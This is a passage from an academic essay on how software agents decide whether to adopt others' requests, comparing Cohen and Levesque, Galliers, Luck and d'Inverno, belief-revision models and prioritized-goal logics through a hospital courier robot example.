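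The second part of the argument concerns other people. Bratman's later essay *Rational Planning Agency* says that plans help organise our lives over time and socially, and lists consistency and stability among the norms of planning. If X has accepted the delivery, the laboratory can reserve a machine for 10:05 and tell a doctor when to expect the result. Shapiro and colleagues prove a version of the guarantee the laboratory needs. An existing goal survives any action except a cancellation, as long as the agent knows that the action doesn't affect whether the goal holds.

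With a courier that always obeyed the latest request, the laboratory's plan would depend on whom it happened to meet. If each of twelve people in the corridor had a one-in-ten chance of asking for something incompatible with the delivery, and they acted independently, the courier would get through undisturbed about 28% of the time. A helpful courier would turn them all down, and whoever asked would know at once. Y could then look for someone else, or wedge the door open with a chair. In the other case the laboratory might learn only at 10:00 that no sample was coming. (Partners with a joint commitment, who must tell one another before dropping a shared goal, have another kind of protection.)

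The argument supports a strong presumption in favour of existing goals, but not necessarily an absolute rule. Bratman and his co-authors also want their agent to be able to weigh competing alternatives. An agent could ignore nearly all incompatible requests, and save nearly all the time it would spend considering them, while still stopping to think when someone shouts that they are drowning. The argument also gives no reason to prefer one goal over another because it arrived a minute earlier, since either would give other people something stable to plan on. It does show that switching has a drawback even if the new goal is somewhat better, because other people may already have acted on the old one.

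### Can anyone change its mind?

Galliers objected that Cohen and Levesque's helpful agents cannot be persuaded to change their goals. Suppose an agent has the goal of doing a, which is incompatible with doing b. The agent then has the goal that it will not eventually do b, which in this logic is equivalent to the goal of never doing b. HELPFUL makes an exception for such goals, so when someone asks for b, the agent keeps to a, however long the conversation goes on.

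Galliers thought this defeated the purpose of a theory of dialogue, since people often talk to settle a disagreement. She compared the result with a theory of Perrault's in which an agent's existing beliefs always persist, a simplification he acknowledged. She concluded that both theories have to assume the agents do not disagree in the first place.

The obvious reply to Galliers's objection is that goals in the later theory have reasons, and one can argue with those reasons. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) call an agent "fanatically" committed if its persistent goals have no such reasons, and call commitment that has them "relativized". Galliers's objection is right about fanatically committed agents. She knew that relativized goals could lapse, and asked whether conversation could cause them to lapse.

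New information can sometimes remove the conflict between a request and an agent's own goal. Say X has been asked to hold a door but has the goal of not holding it, because it is delivering a sample that a ward needs by 10:00. Y, a nurse on that ward, tells X that the patient went home an hour ago and the ward no longer needs the test. Cohen and Levesque's 1985 paper includes a rule under which an agent that regards someone as more expert on a question adopts that person's beliefs about it. If X regards Y as more expert on what the ward needs, it comes to believe that the sample isn't needed and may drop the delivery. It then no longer has the goal of not holding the door, so a helpful X must hold it.

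The reply depends on X accepting what Y tells it, even though X previously believed the opposite. The 1985 rule about experts makes no exception for a hearer that already has a contrary belief. Galliers, though, understood Cohen and Levesque's agents to adopt new beliefs only when these don't contradict old ones. If she was right, X would dismiss the news about the patient, and her objection would apply to its beliefs instead of its goals. But a designer could let X revise its beliefs without changing the theory of persistent goals, so this doesn't seem to be a serious problem for the reply.

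A more serious problem is that Y can argue only about whether X's reason still holds. Suppose the ward does still need the sample, and Y wants the door held to get a bleeding patient through on a trolley. Even if X believes Y, it has no ground for dropping the delivery, because the ward still needs the sample. Y can persuade X that its errand is pointless, but not that something else is more important. Willie has the same trouble with Sally. Fred is still thirsty and there is beer in the fridge, so Willie still has his reason for going to the kitchen, whatever is happening in the bathroom. Galliers wanted agents that could change their minds in cases like these, and the reply doesn't provide them.

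In the 2005 system, even news about the patient going home would make no difference, because goals have no reasons attached. The theorem that protects the laboratory's plans also applies to X's goal of not holding the door, so X keeps that goal whatever Y tells it. Galliers's objection can therefore be proved for this system. Y can get X to hold the door only by persuading the dispatcher to cancel the delivery and then asking X again.

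A hospital might prefer that arrangement, since the dispatcher probably knows more than X about what the sample is for. But it requires a call to the dispatcher, a cancellation and a second request while the patient is bleeding. It also fails if the dispatcher doesn't answer.

With relativized goals, a designer can do better by choosing the reason carefully. X's reason for delivering could be that the ward needs the sample and no patient along the route is in danger. X would then lose that reason when Y told it about the trolley, and could stop and help. But each such condition covers only an emergency that the designer has foreseen. To cover unforeseen ones, the reason would have to be something as general as "nothing more important has come up". X could find out whether that was still true only by comparing the delivery with each new request, which would make it a reassessing agent.

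## The case for letting the hearer decide by its own preferences

A courier, X, that reassesses its goals finds out why Y wants the door held and weighs that reason against its delivery. X drives on if Y is moving an armchair, but can stop if Y has a bleeding patient on a trolley, even though the ward still needs the sample and nobody programmed X for this emergency. Galliers worked out a logic for such hearers, in which agents control what they come to believe and pursue but can persuade one another.

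### What it is to prefer one thing to another

In her theory, an agent prefers the option that satisfies more of its goals and fits more of its beliefs, though some goals and beliefs count for more than others. Her example is someone planning a Sunday. Working would finish an overdue paper, impress people and avoid letting down a colleague. Going to the park would only please the children, but that one goal may outweigh the rest. If the colleague then mentions that promotion is at stake, the person may decide to work, because something they already cared about now seems to depend on the choice.

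The formal definition is much thinner:

$$(\text{PREFER } x\; p\; q) = (\text{BEL } x\; [(\text{BEL } x\; \Diamond(p \vee q)) \supset (\text{GOAL } x\; \Diamond p) \wedge \neg(\text{GOAL } x\; \Diamond q)])$$

An agent x prefers p to q if x believes that, when faced with the two, it would have p as a goal and not q. Her Assumption 1 adds that x is right about this, so if x has the preference and believes that one or the other will happen, it forms the goal of p and not q.

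Galliers gives each agent a ready-made set of preferences, without the weights from the Sunday example. She had hoped to define preference as a function that would calculate those weights, but found it too difficult. The function would have had to compare infinite sets of propositions, and to start again whenever the conversation changed somebody's mind.

### From hearing a request to adopting its goal

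Her main result about requests is Theorem 2:

$$(\text{BEL } x\; (\text{GOAL } y\; \Diamond q)) \wedge (\text{PREFER } x\; q\; \neg q) \supset (\text{GOAL } x\; \Diamond q)$$

If x recognises that y has the goal q, and x prefers q to its opposite, then x takes on the goal. The proof has three steps. Let q be X holding the door:

1. X believes that Y wants it to hold the door.
2. By Assumption 3, an agent that recognises such a goal believes that it will either do what the other wants or not do it. So X believes that it will either hold the door or not, and we are given that it prefers to hold it.
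3. Assumption 1, applied to these two options, gives X the goal of holding the door.

Unlike HELPFUL, the theorem makes no exception for a hearer with a conflicting goal. X's preference already accounts for the conflict, because X compares holding the door and delivering the sample late with not holding the door. If X still prefers to hold the door, it must give up its goal of delivering the sample on time, since its goals have to be consistent.

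Assumption 4 covers this change of mind:

$$(\text{BEL } x\; \neg\Diamond(\text{DONE } x\; a)) \wedge (\text{BEL } x\; (\text{GOAL } y\; \Diamond(\text{DONE } x\; a)))$$
$$\supset (\text{BEFORE } (\text{PREFER } x\; \Diamond(\text{DONE } x\; a)\; \neg\Diamond(\text{DONE } x\; a))\; (\text{BEL } x\; \Diamond(\text{DONE } x\; a)))$$

X initially believes that it will never hold the door, though it recognises that Y wants it to. X will not come to believe that it will hold the door until X itself prefers to.

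This conflicts with the theory's definition of a persistent goal, which Galliers took unchanged from Cohen and Levesque. Under that definition, Y's patient is no reason for X to drop the delivery while the ward still needs the sample. Theorem 2 then gives X a goal that it cannot consistently have. A designer could repair this by making each persistent goal depend on the agent still preferring it. But then every commitment is open to reconsideration, which takes up the thinking time that Bratman and colleagues wanted plans to save.

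Step 2 of the proof has a deeper fault, which makes the theorem close to a tautology. Since Assumption 3 adds nothing to what X already believes, X's preference alone gives it the goal, and Y's request has no effect. An agent that prefers holding the door to not holding it was going to hold it anyway, so holding it would not be goal adoption.

Her commentary gives a better account. New information, she writes, changes what each option involves, so the agent is then comparing different things. X prefers not to stop before learning about the patient, and prefers to stop afterward. This isn't circular, but the change of preference now entirely explains X's decision, and her formulas don't describe that change. Predicting what X will do requires the weights she left out. The rule survives this objection, since a hospital could supply its own weights.

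### Whether the requester expected it to work

Theorem 2 gives the hearer a goal. Assumption 6 makes it a persistent goal, and ties it to a belief about the requester:

$$(\text{BEL } x\; (\text{GOAL } y\; \Diamond q)) \wedge (\text{PREFER } x\; q\; \neg q) \supset (\text{P-R-GOAL } x\; q\; (\text{BEL } x\; (\text{Gd-STRAT } y\; x\; \Diamond q)))$$

X stays committed to holding the door only while it believes that getting X to hold it was a "good strategy" for Y. The definition, with y as the requester and x as the hearer, is:

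$$(\text{Gd-STRAT } y\; x\; p) = (\text{INTERESTS } y\; p) \wedge \forall q\,\forall s\,\forall e\; \{p?;\, e;\, q?\}\; (\text{INTERESTS } y\; (\text{CA } x\; e\; q\; s\; r))$$

Something is in y's INTERESTS if y has it as a goal and believes it will happen. CA is a committed attempt by x to achieve q by doing e, for reason r and in the hope of a further effect s. So Y must want X to hold the door, expect X to do it, and expect to be happy with whatever X tries to do next.

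This replaces Cohen and Levesque's assumption that speakers are sincere. In one of Galliers's examples, a visitor gets up to leave and the hostess asks whether she really has to go so soon. The hostess is only being polite, and politeness requires her to hide that. But both of them know the visitor has never stayed on before, so the visitor can infer that the hostess didn't expect her to stay and must have wanted to seem hospitable. A hearer that checked only for obvious insincerity would take the question as a real request and stay.

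The reason r in the definition is that x's next move is a good strategy for x. To judge Y's request, X therefore has to consider what Y thought about X's strategy, which depends on what X thinks about Y's, and so on forever. Galliers proposes to avoid this regress by stopping after a fixed number of rounds. She argues that speakers seldom need to think beyond what the other person might say next and whether they would like it. This shortcut is sensible, but she doesn't give the number of rounds, and a hearer that stops early can misread someone who thinks one round further. She also admits that this kind of reasoning is demanding and that the theory has no test for when it's worthwhile.

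The definition has another consequence that she doesn't discuss. Suppose Sally is drowning and calls to Willie, although she expects it to go on fetching Fred's beer. She doesn't believe that it will come, so its coming is not in her INTERESTS as defined. If Willie knows this, it may drop the goal of helping her, even though it prefers to help. The logic has no probabilities, so it can't represent help that is unlikely but worth asking for. The definition could instead require only that the requester not think success impossible. Willie would then help Sally, but the visitor could no longer tell that the hostess is insincere.

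### Three postures

Galliers uses "posture" for the attitude that one agent has towards another on a particular matter, and defines three postures by what the agent believes and wants. X is in *cooperation* with Y if it recognises that Y wants the door held, prefers to hold it, and is committed to doing so for as long as Y wants it. It is in *conflict* if it believes that Y's goal is opposed to its own and is committed to changing Y's goal:

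$$(\text{G-CONFL-1 } x\; y\; p) = (\text{GOAL } x\; \Diamond p) \wedge (\text{BEL } x\; (\text{GOAL } y\; \Diamond\neg p)) \wedge (\text{P-R-GOAL } x\; (\text{GOAL } y\; \Diamond p)\; q)$$

Here q is x's reason for wanting to change y's mind. If X neither takes on Y's goal nor tries to change it, X's posture is *indifference*.

This kind of conflict is narrower than a goal conflict. If X rolls past without a word, there is a goal conflict, but X is indifferent. If X calls out that it has an urgent sample and that a chair would hold the door, X is in conflict with Y and is trying to end the conflict. The definition depends on what X believes, so X can be in conflict with someone who is unaware of any problem. The conflict lasts until X stops trying to change Y's mind, whether it has succeeded or given up.

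She also distinguishes managing a conflict, which means choosing the best thing to do while it lasts, from resolving it, which requires somebody to change their mind. A helpful courier can manage its conflict with Y by refusing. A reassessing courier can resolve the conflict by changing its own mind or persuading Y.

### Why conflict might be worth having

Galliers draws her positive argument from sociology. In the 1950s Lewis Coser revived Georg Simmel's ideas and argued that conflict helps a society survive change. When people object to an arrangement, others learn that it no longer suits everyone and can adjust it. Coser wrote that societies that suppress conflict "smother a useful warning signal", and resentment builds until they break down. Many small quarrels that cut across one another are also safer than a single large division. Galliers concludes that agents built to comply make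 a system rigid, because their compliance hides the problem.

Suppose an automatic door in the hospital breaks, and benevolent couriers stop to hold it whenever anyone asks. Samples start arriving late, and the laboratory doesn't know why. If the couriers objected each time, the staff would soon discover that the broken door was delaying samples, and might have it repaired.

The evidence for the general claim is weaker than the example suggests. Coser was writing about people, and Galliers extends his claim to machines by analogy, with examples such as stags that fight every year to settle dominance and earthquakes that relieve strain in the earth's crust. Coser also thought that conflict damages groups that have no tolerance for it or no institutions to handle it, so a courier's objections are useful only if someone is there to act on them. The argument also supports voicing conflicts more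 than it supports any rule for deciding them. A helpful courier that refused and explained why would give the staff the same warning, but a reassessing courier can also respond to the new situation itself, before anyone has changed the instructions.

She also cites Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments to show that designers needn't impose benevolence. Programs repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The simplest entry won by cooperating on the first move and then copying its opponent's previous move. The result shows that self-interested players can end up cooperating if they are likely to meet again and don't know which meeting will be their last. Those conditions don't hold between X and a visitor who is leaving the hospital for good. The programs also didn't have to decide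 whether to adopt one another's goals.

### The electricians

Galliers tried out the theory on two existing dialogues. The first is a transcript of a real negotiation between a factory's management and three of its electricians. Management wanted them to be on call for breakdowns on bank holidays, and they refused. Each side's goal depends on a reason, so each tries to discover the other's reason and undermine it.

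Management first guesses that r is about pay, but the electricians reply, "We don't want money for it." The electricians guess that q is a belief that nobody else can do the work, and suggest that management find someone else to call. Eventually they reveal the real r, which is that they want to go out on their holidays and can't if they have to sit at home by the telephone. Management then dwells on the difficulty they are causing. It suggests a recruit who would cover every bank holiday, which the electricians reject as unfair to the recruit. They begin to apologise, and one admits to having a conscience about the problem. The two sides finally agree to take on two more men and have each of the five cover one bank holiday a year, in rotation.

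On her reading, management changed the context in which the electricians weighed their preferences until they believed that being on call was compatible with going out. The theory gives a purpose to every move in the conversation, and the guilt and apologies do look like signs of people weighing one thing against another. But the outcome doesn't favour her rule over its rivals. If the electricians refused because they would lose their holidays, a rota that takes one holiday a year largely removes that reason, so a helpful agent whose goals have reasons could have accepted it too. The electricians also agreed to something different from what they had refused, since the original demand was for cover with no extra men.

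### Othello's mistake

Galliers's other test uses the scene in which Iago persuades Othello that his wife, Desdemona, is having an affair with Cassio. Galliers treats forming a belief in dialogue much like adopting a goal. A hearer forms a belief either because it has evidence, or because it recognises that the speaker wants it to and it prefers to do so. Iago wants revenge on Othello and knows there is no affair. Othello loves his wife and prefers to think her faithful, so a plain accusation would probably fail.

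Iago changes what Othello prefers to believe. He asks whether Cassio knew about the courtship, then hesitates to explain why he asked. He warns Othello against jealousy and reminds him that Desdemona deceived her father. By then Othello can no longer believe both that Iago is honest and that his wife is faithful. His trust in Iago is the stronger belief, so he now prefers to give up his belief in her faithfulness. Iago produces the handkerchief as evidence only after this.

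Othello meets every condition in Assumption 6. He recognises what Iago wants him to believe, comes to prefer believing it, and has no doubt that Iago means him to. Galliers describes his posture at this stage as cooperation. The good-strategy condition excludes jokes and polite formulas but not Iago's deception, because Iago really does aim to make Othello believe him. Othello's deliberation doesn't protect him, because Iago has supplied what he deliberates about. A helpful agent can also be deceived, for example if someone falsely tells it that a patient has gone home. The reassessing agent has more to lose, because a false report of an emergency can displace a goal it still has reason to pursue.

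The scene also shows why it is odd to let preference decide beliefs. X may reasonably hold the door because it prefers to, but it would be a poor courier if it believed the sample was no longer needed because it preferred to believe that. Othello's choice is less strange because he is judging which of two people to trust, but that is a question of evidence rather than preference.

Galliers had earlier modelled the same scene as a game with ranked outcomes. For Othello, punishing Desdemona and Cassio scores 1, the lowest rank, punishing Iago scores 2, and doing nothing about the lie scores 3. Under this ranking, Othello should decide that Iago is mistaken and carry on as before, and Iago should not bother to lie. The play goes otherwise, so she concluded that the ranking had left out how strongly Othello held his beliefs. This led her to the account of preference in terms of strengths, and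 she later built a model of belief revision around the same idea.

So *Othello* helped shape the theory it was then used to test. In both dialogues, Galliers also knew how the conversation ended before she worked out what the speakers believed and preferred, so she could probably have explained a strike or a loyal Othello equally well. She presents the analyses as a way of refining a theory before anyone programs it. They show that the theory's vocabulary can describe a complicated conversation, but they are not evidence that agents built this way would cooperate well.

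### Agents with motives of their own

Galliers lets the hearer's preferences decide. Others went further and held that an autonomous agent takes on a goal only for its own reasons. Mark d'Inverno and Michael Luck, in *Understanding Autonomous Interaction* (1996), wrote that such an agent "will behave only in a selfish way", and that cooperation happens only when each party sees an advantage in it. Cristiano Castelfranchi, in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), distinguished executive autonomy, the freedom to choose how to carry out a task, from motivational autonomy, control over which goals to have. If X can choose its route to the laboratory but can't decide whether to make the delivery, it has only executive autonomy.

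The practical argument for this view is that an agent that takes its goals directly from others has no defence against them. Castelfranchi therefore wanted agents to filter what others tell them twice, once before believing it and again before acting on it. He dismissed "universally and genetically benevolent agents" as neither autonomous nor rational. Mohamed and Huhns quote this remark and reply that a benevolent agent is autonomous because it helps without being asked. That may be true of the driver in their example who moves the mattress, but it doesn't defend an agent that does whatever anyone asks.

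Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, give the details of how their agents choose. They separate goals from motivations. A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, such as having robbed a bank. A motivation, such as greed, is a standing source of goals and has a strength, which may be fixed or may vary with circumstances. One function scores possible new goals:

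$$\text{motiveeffect} : \mathbb{P}\,\text{Motivation} \rightarrow \mathbb{P}\,\text{Goal} \rightarrow \mathbb{P}\,\text{Goal} \rightarrow \mathbb{Z}$$

A function takes the agent's motivations, its existing goals and a set of goals it might add, and returns a whole number as the score for that set. The agent adds the set with the highest score, so it adopts goals it has recognised in another agent only if no other set it knows of would score higher. A similar function scores the effect of dropping goals.

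They leave the scoring to the designer, so this example uses a simple rule in which a goal is worth the strength of the motivation it serves. X has two motivations. Punctuality has a fixed strength of 6, while concern for others is normally 2 but rises to 9 if someone is in danger. The table shows how much X would gain or lose compared with carrying on as it is.

| What X does | Y has an armchair | Y has a bleeding patient |
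|---|---|---|
| Keeps delivering | 0 | 0 |
| Drops the delivery and does nothing else | −6 | −6 |
| Drops the delivery and holds the door | −4 | +3 |

X should drive past the armchair and stop for the patient. But Luck and d'Inverno treat adding and dropping goals as separate operations, and say that an agent should not add a goal that is incompatible with those it has. X therefore can't add the door goal while it still has the delivery goal, and it won't drop the delivery first because that step alone loses 6. So it behaves like a helpful agent and leaves the patient waiting. Scoring the exchange as a single step fixes this, because the exchange as a whole is worth 3.

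Using one number also has a drawback, which is that less important goals can add up to outweigh a more important one. If a second urgent sample in X's tray were also worth 6, the deliveries would total 12 and X would drive past the patient. Conte (1999), in *Artificial social intelligence*, points out that people often will not trade one goal for another, whatever the costs and benefits, because "goals often are not interchangeable". A hospital would presumably want no number of punctual samples to outweigh a life, so it would need to rank goals as well as add up their values.

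An agent's own reasons may not be good ones. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), which summarises a book by Conte and Castelfranchi, points out that agents can have false beliefs about their own interests, and that one agent can influence another to adopt a goal that is not in the other's interest. Othello, for example, adopts such a goal under Iago's influence.

### Whether this is still cooperation

Whether X counts as cooperative when it helps only for reasons of its own depends largely on what those reasons are. Mohamed and Huhns report three types of goal adoption from Castelfranchi's work. In *terminal* adoption, the agent takes on another's goal without seeking any advantage for itself. In *instrumental* adoption, it expects to gain something. For example, a farmer who feeds chickens satisfies their goal of eating and gets more food as a result. In *cooperative* adoption, the agent takes on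 the other's goal because they share it.

X might hold the door simply because Y is struggling, which would be terminal adoption. If X has no arm to press the lift button and wants Y to press it later, the adoption is instrumental. Conte would say that X depends on Y to reach the next floor, since Y can do something that X needs and can't do itself. Such dependence gives even a selfish agent a reason to help. If X and Y are both trying to get the same patient to the operating theatre, the adoption is cooperative.

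Even an agent that is always selfish can adopt a goal terminally, because goals differ from motivations. Holding the door for a stranger may advance none of X's goals and still satisfy its concern for others. Such an agent is selfish only in the sense that the concern is its own. In *Lending a Hand*, Schmid (2009) objects to a similar philosophical account, which explains altruism as acting on one's own benevolent desires. He writes that limiting altruism to such desires pulls the concept's teeth. The word "selfish" has much the same problem, because if it covers both Iago and someone who stops to help a bleeding stranger, it is no longer of much use to a designer.

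Someone also has to give a machine its motivations. Castelfranchi (2011) lists a fixed set of motives engineered by a designer as one source of goals, and separates goals that an agent adopts from those imposed on it with no real choice. But suppose the hospital installs a motivation to please whoever spoke last, and makes it stronger than all the others combined. X would then comply with every request, for a reason of its own. With a different scoring function, it would refuse any request that conflicted with an existing goal. The requirement that agents act on their own motives is therefore compatible with all three rules, and the hospital still has to decide which motives to install. *Autonomy* presents both an absolute theory of autonomy and a weaker, practical version, and advises against being dogmatic about the notion in practice.

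Luck and d'Inverno draw a useful distinction between cooperation and "engagement". If Anne knocks Bill out and lays him against the door to stop a draught, Bill is serving her goal, but he is only engaged. He cooperates only if he recognises her goal and adopts it voluntarily, as when she asks for help moving a table and he could have said no. By this standard, a reassessing agent that agrees to a request is cooperating, and a robot that could not refuse would not be.

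Galliers's definition also counts a willing hearer as cooperative, whether it adopts the goal terminally or instrumentally. It requires only that X prefers to hold the door and is committed to doing so because Y wants it. The two kinds of adoption can lead to different behavior when circumstances change. If Y mentions that today is her last day at the hospital, an X that was counting on her help with the lift no longer has a reason to stay, while an X moved by her difficulty will keep holding the door.

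## How to weigh the strength of beliefs and the priority of goals

The instruction "weigh Y's request against the delivery" is too vague to program into a courier. X may have to decide whether there really is a bleeding patient on a trolley, which is a question of fact, and whether that patient matters more than the sample, which is a question of priority. Galliers's 1988 preference rule combined the two questions and gave no weights for either. Later researchers developed procedures for the weighing, but most of these handle only one of the questions.

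### Where a belief came from

In *Belief revision and a theory of communication*, Galliers (1990) described agents that choose whether and how to revise their beliefs, rather than automatically accepting new evidence as true. She measured a belief's strength by how well it persists when challenged, without using numbers.

Cawsey, Galliers and colleagues, in *Automating the librarian*, turned this idea into a working program in the early 1990s. Their long-term aim was to build a system that could help a reader search databases of publications, as a librarian does. They called the part of the program that revises beliefs the Increased Coherence Model.

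An agent built on this model treats every belief it accepts as certain. X would not be 70% sure that the ward needs its sample. It would simply believe it, but it would give up some beliefs more readily than others. This depends partly on endorsements, which are labels that record where a belief came from. Only assumptions have them, meaning beliefs that the agent has not worked out from other beliefs. The ranking runs from the strongest to the weakest:

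| Rank | Endorsement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong first-hand evidence | X sees that the patient's bed is empty |
| 2 | Strong testimony, or specific information | Y says, "She went home an hour ago" |
| 3 | Weak first-hand evidence | X glimpses what may be an empty bed |
| 4 | Weak testimony, or a general default | Y says, "I think she's gone home" |
| 5 | Strong value | Samples ought to arrive on time |
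| 6 | Weak value | It is polite to stop for people |
| 7 | Hypothesis | She might have gone home |

### The four stages

When the agent hears something new, it also constructs the opposite claim and considers accepting either one. It then compares whole sets of beliefs in four stages:

1. **Consistency.** It builds the largest sets of beliefs that contain no contradiction and bear on its core beliefs, which are the ones that matter in the present situation.
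2. **Connectivity.** It counts how many core beliefs gain extra support from other beliefs in each set.
3. **Endorsement.** It compares the labels on the assumptions, looking for strong first-hand evidence, then for strong testimony and specific information, and only after that for anything weaker.
4. **Conservation.** It chooses the set that overlaps most with what it believed before.

Each stage filters the sets, and the agent goes on to the next stage only if some are still tied. If sets remain tied after the last stage, the agent keeps them all as alternatives and has a reason to ask a question.

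Suppose Y asks X to hold the door and adds that X has plenty of time, because the patient whose sample it is carrying has gone home. X's core question is whether the ward still needs the sample, and it already has two arguments about this. One is that patients usually stay until their results arrive, a default assumption that implies the ward needs the sample. The other is that the ward doesn't need it if the patient has gone home, which was only a hypothesis until Y spoke.

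At the first stage, X gets two consistent sets, one with the patient on the ward and one with the patient at home. They tie on connectivity, because each contains one argument for one answer. The result then depends on how Y speaks. If Y says "I think she's gone home", this is weak testimony, which ranks the same as a default, so the sets stay tied. Conservation then makes X keep its old belief and drive on. If Y says "She went home an hour ago", this is strong testimony, which outranks the default. X concludes that the ward doesn't need the sample, so it no longer has a reason to deliver it and can hold the door.

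Cawsey and colleagues use a similar example. A car owner expects a repair bill and still expects one after a garage assistant says he doesn't think there is anything to pay. She changes her mind only when the proprietor firmly tells her there is nothing to pay.

The order of the stages can also lead X to accept a story that contradicts what it has seen. Suppose X also wants to know why the ward has stopped answering its messages, and Y's story would explain that too. The set that includes the story now supports two core beliefs, while its rival supports one, so X accepts the story at the second stage and never compares endorsements. Applied strictly, the procedure would have X accept the story even after seeing the patient in bed, because perception counts only at the third stage. The order saves computing because the agent can discard sets early, but Cawsey and colleagues justify it mainly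 on the grounds that it seems intuitively right. A designer might prefer to let strong first-hand evidence overrule a story that explains more.

### Values rank below hearsay

The ranking puts values, such as ethical and social ones, below even weak testimony. This makes sense in a dispute about facts. X shouldn't believe that a patient is still on the ward just because that would make its delivery worthwhile. The ranking corrects an oddity in the 1988 theory, which let an agent's preferences decide what it believed.

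But the same ranking would protect X's commitments poorly. If the hospital stores "samples ought to arrive on time" as a value, and Y says "I don't think it matters if they're late", Y's remark outranks the value. Unless connectivity favours the value, anyone could remove X's values by contradicting them. A designer who uses this ranking has to store X's commitments somewhere else, for example as goals.

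Cawsey and colleagues wrote that they still had to extend the model to goals, intentions and plans, and that their first system acquired its tasks in a "somewhat arbitrarily determined" way from the details of messages and changes of belief. In the courier example, X can use the model to judge whether the patient has gone home, but not to decide what to do if the ward needs the sample and Y needs the door.

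*Belief revision and dialogue management in information retrieval* (Logan, Reece and colleagues, 1994) describes a later version that revised intentions as well as beliefs. The paper reports that parts of the belief theory caused problems, but that the theory could capture how readers and librarians talk while searching for literature. The system still had very little knowledge and a limited ability to hold a conversation.

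### How long an argument lasts

In one of the librarian's conversations, a reader wants material on relations between Greece and Turkey after 1974. The program suggests a history database because it can search that database by date, but the reader firmly says no. The module that chooses databases receives this answer through another module, which it doesn't treat as knowledgeable about databases, so it gives the firm "no" little weight. It keeps its suggestion and explains that the database can be searched by date, and the reader gives in without much enthusiasm.

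The researchers modelled this on a recorded conversation with a human librarian, in which the reader eventually said "Well. Maybe. Maybe OK maybe." They chose the program's starting beliefs to fit that conversation, so the example shows that the model can reproduce such an exchange but doesn't show that it can predict one. They also admitted that the system was unacceptably slow.

The argument about the database ends after one objection and one explanation. Logan and colleagues thought this was typical of the library conversations they studied, and wrote that "in no cases does negotiation extend beyond the initial belief conflict" and its immediate resolution. In *Response Generation in Collaborative Negotiation* (1995), Chu-Carroll and Carberry objected that people argue for longer in other kinds of consultation. They cite two collections of transcripts but give no count of the longer arguments.

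Both findings could be right. A reader who asks a librarian for help with databases has little reason to keep arguing about them. But a general model has to allow for longer arguments if they happen at all, so Chu-Carroll and Carberry have the better case on design.

In their model, one agent proposes something and the other evaluates it. If the second agent doesn't accept the proposal, it suggests a change, which the first agent then evaluates. Since a suggested change is itself a proposal, the argument can continue for any number of rounds.

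In their main example, the system believes Dr. Smith is teaching artificial intelligence next semester, but the user says he isn't because he is going on sabbatical. The system agrees that someone on sabbatical wouldn't be teaching, but it has two reasons to doubt that Smith is going on one. He has postponed it until 1997, and he may want to spend it only at IBM, which he won't be visiting next year.

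The system rates each piece of evidence using the weakest link assumption from Walker's *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue* (1992), which holds that evidence is only as strong as the weaker of the fact itself and its connection to the conclusion. The postponement is well established and clearly rules out a sabbatical next year, so it is in the strongest of the system's three classes. The IBM evidence is one class lower because the system's belief in the fact is weaker. This difference is enough for the system to reject the sabbatical. If the evidence on the two sides had been nearly equal, the system would have exchanged more information with the user before deciding.

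The agent then argues about the sabbatical instead of the course, because the user's conclusion rests only on the sabbatical. It mentions only the postponement, the evidence it is surest of. If its reasons had been equally strong, it would have preferred one that was new to the user, and after that the one needing the fewest steps. So if Y tells X that X has time to hold the door because the lift is waiting, and X knows the lift is broken, X should say that the lift is broken rather than just repeat that it is in a hurry.

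The weakest link rule can give a different answer from the Increased Coherence Model. Suppose Y firmly says that the patient has gone home, but X only guesses that this makes the test unnecessary, since the result might go to her family doctor. Under the weakest link rule, Y's argument is no stronger than that guess. The Increased Coherence Model relies on strong endorsements in the whole set and can disregard weak ones, so Y's firm statement could be enough for X to accept the argument despite the guess. The weakest link rule looks safer for a courier that might abandon a blood sample.

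Chu-Carroll and Carberry limit their model to collaborative negotiation, in which the agents are honest and want whatever plan is best for the group. They exclude bargaining like that between a factory and its electricians. Their agents disagree about facts, and the model provides little guidance for cases where X and Y agree on every fact and still want different things.

### Reasons for not accepting

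A conflict of beliefs is only one reason why a hearer may not accept what someone says. Walker lists five, which for X and Y might be:

- X believes something that doesn't fit with it, for example that no trolley is coming.
- X thinks that what Y says is irrelevant.
- X thinks that holding the door won't contribute to their common goal.
- X prefers to do something incompatible, such as delivering the sample.
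- X is willing to help but wants to change how or when, perhaps by holding the door for only one minute.

She studied recordings of a radio phone-in programme about personal finance. The host tells one caller, Joe, that he could have had a particular kind of retirement account last year, and Joe replies that he thought those accounts had only just started. A fact can settle this disagreement. The host tells another caller, Ruth, that he would like her to put $15,000 into a certificate for two and a half years. She checks that she has heard him correctly and then says, "Gee. Not at my age." Ruth understands the advice but doesn't want her money invested that way, and she can reject it without doubting any fact about certificates.

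Walker also proposes that speakers in a cooperative conversation must show disagreement as soon as they detect it. If they don't, the other person will assume they have accepted, and may build further plans on that assumption. X should therefore tell Y at once that it won't stop.

A procedure for revising beliefs can handle Joe's case. Ruth's refusal, and X's refusal when it prefers to deliver the sample, require a way to rank goals.

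### Goals that wait their turn

Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, give every goal a numbered level, with 0 as the most important. The goals on the list may conflict with one another. The agent works down the list to find a consistent set that it will actually pursue. In simplified notation, let $G_n$ be the futures in which the goal at level $n$ comes true, and let $C_{n-1}$ be the futures that remain after the agent has considered all the higher levels. Then:

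$$C_n = \begin{cases} C_{n-1} \cap G_n & \text{if at least one future is in both} \\ C_{n-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent starts with every future that is possible as far as it knows. At each priority level, it keeps only the futures that achieve that level's goal, unless that would leave none. In that case it skips the goal, which becomes inactive but stays on the list. The agent repeats the calculation whenever something happens.

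Suppose the hospital ranks urgent deliveries above favours, and Y wants the door held for an armchair. X ranks the request below its delivery. X cannot hold the door and still deliver on time, so the request is inactive and X drives on. A minute later, X learns that the laboratory has closed, so nobody can accept the sample. The delivery is now impossible, so the request becomes active and X turns back to help without Y having to ask again.

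If Y has a bleeding patient, X gives the request priority over the delivery, so X holds the door and the delivery goal becomes inactive. If a porter then takes over and X drops the goal of holding the door, X resumes the delivery as long as there is still time.

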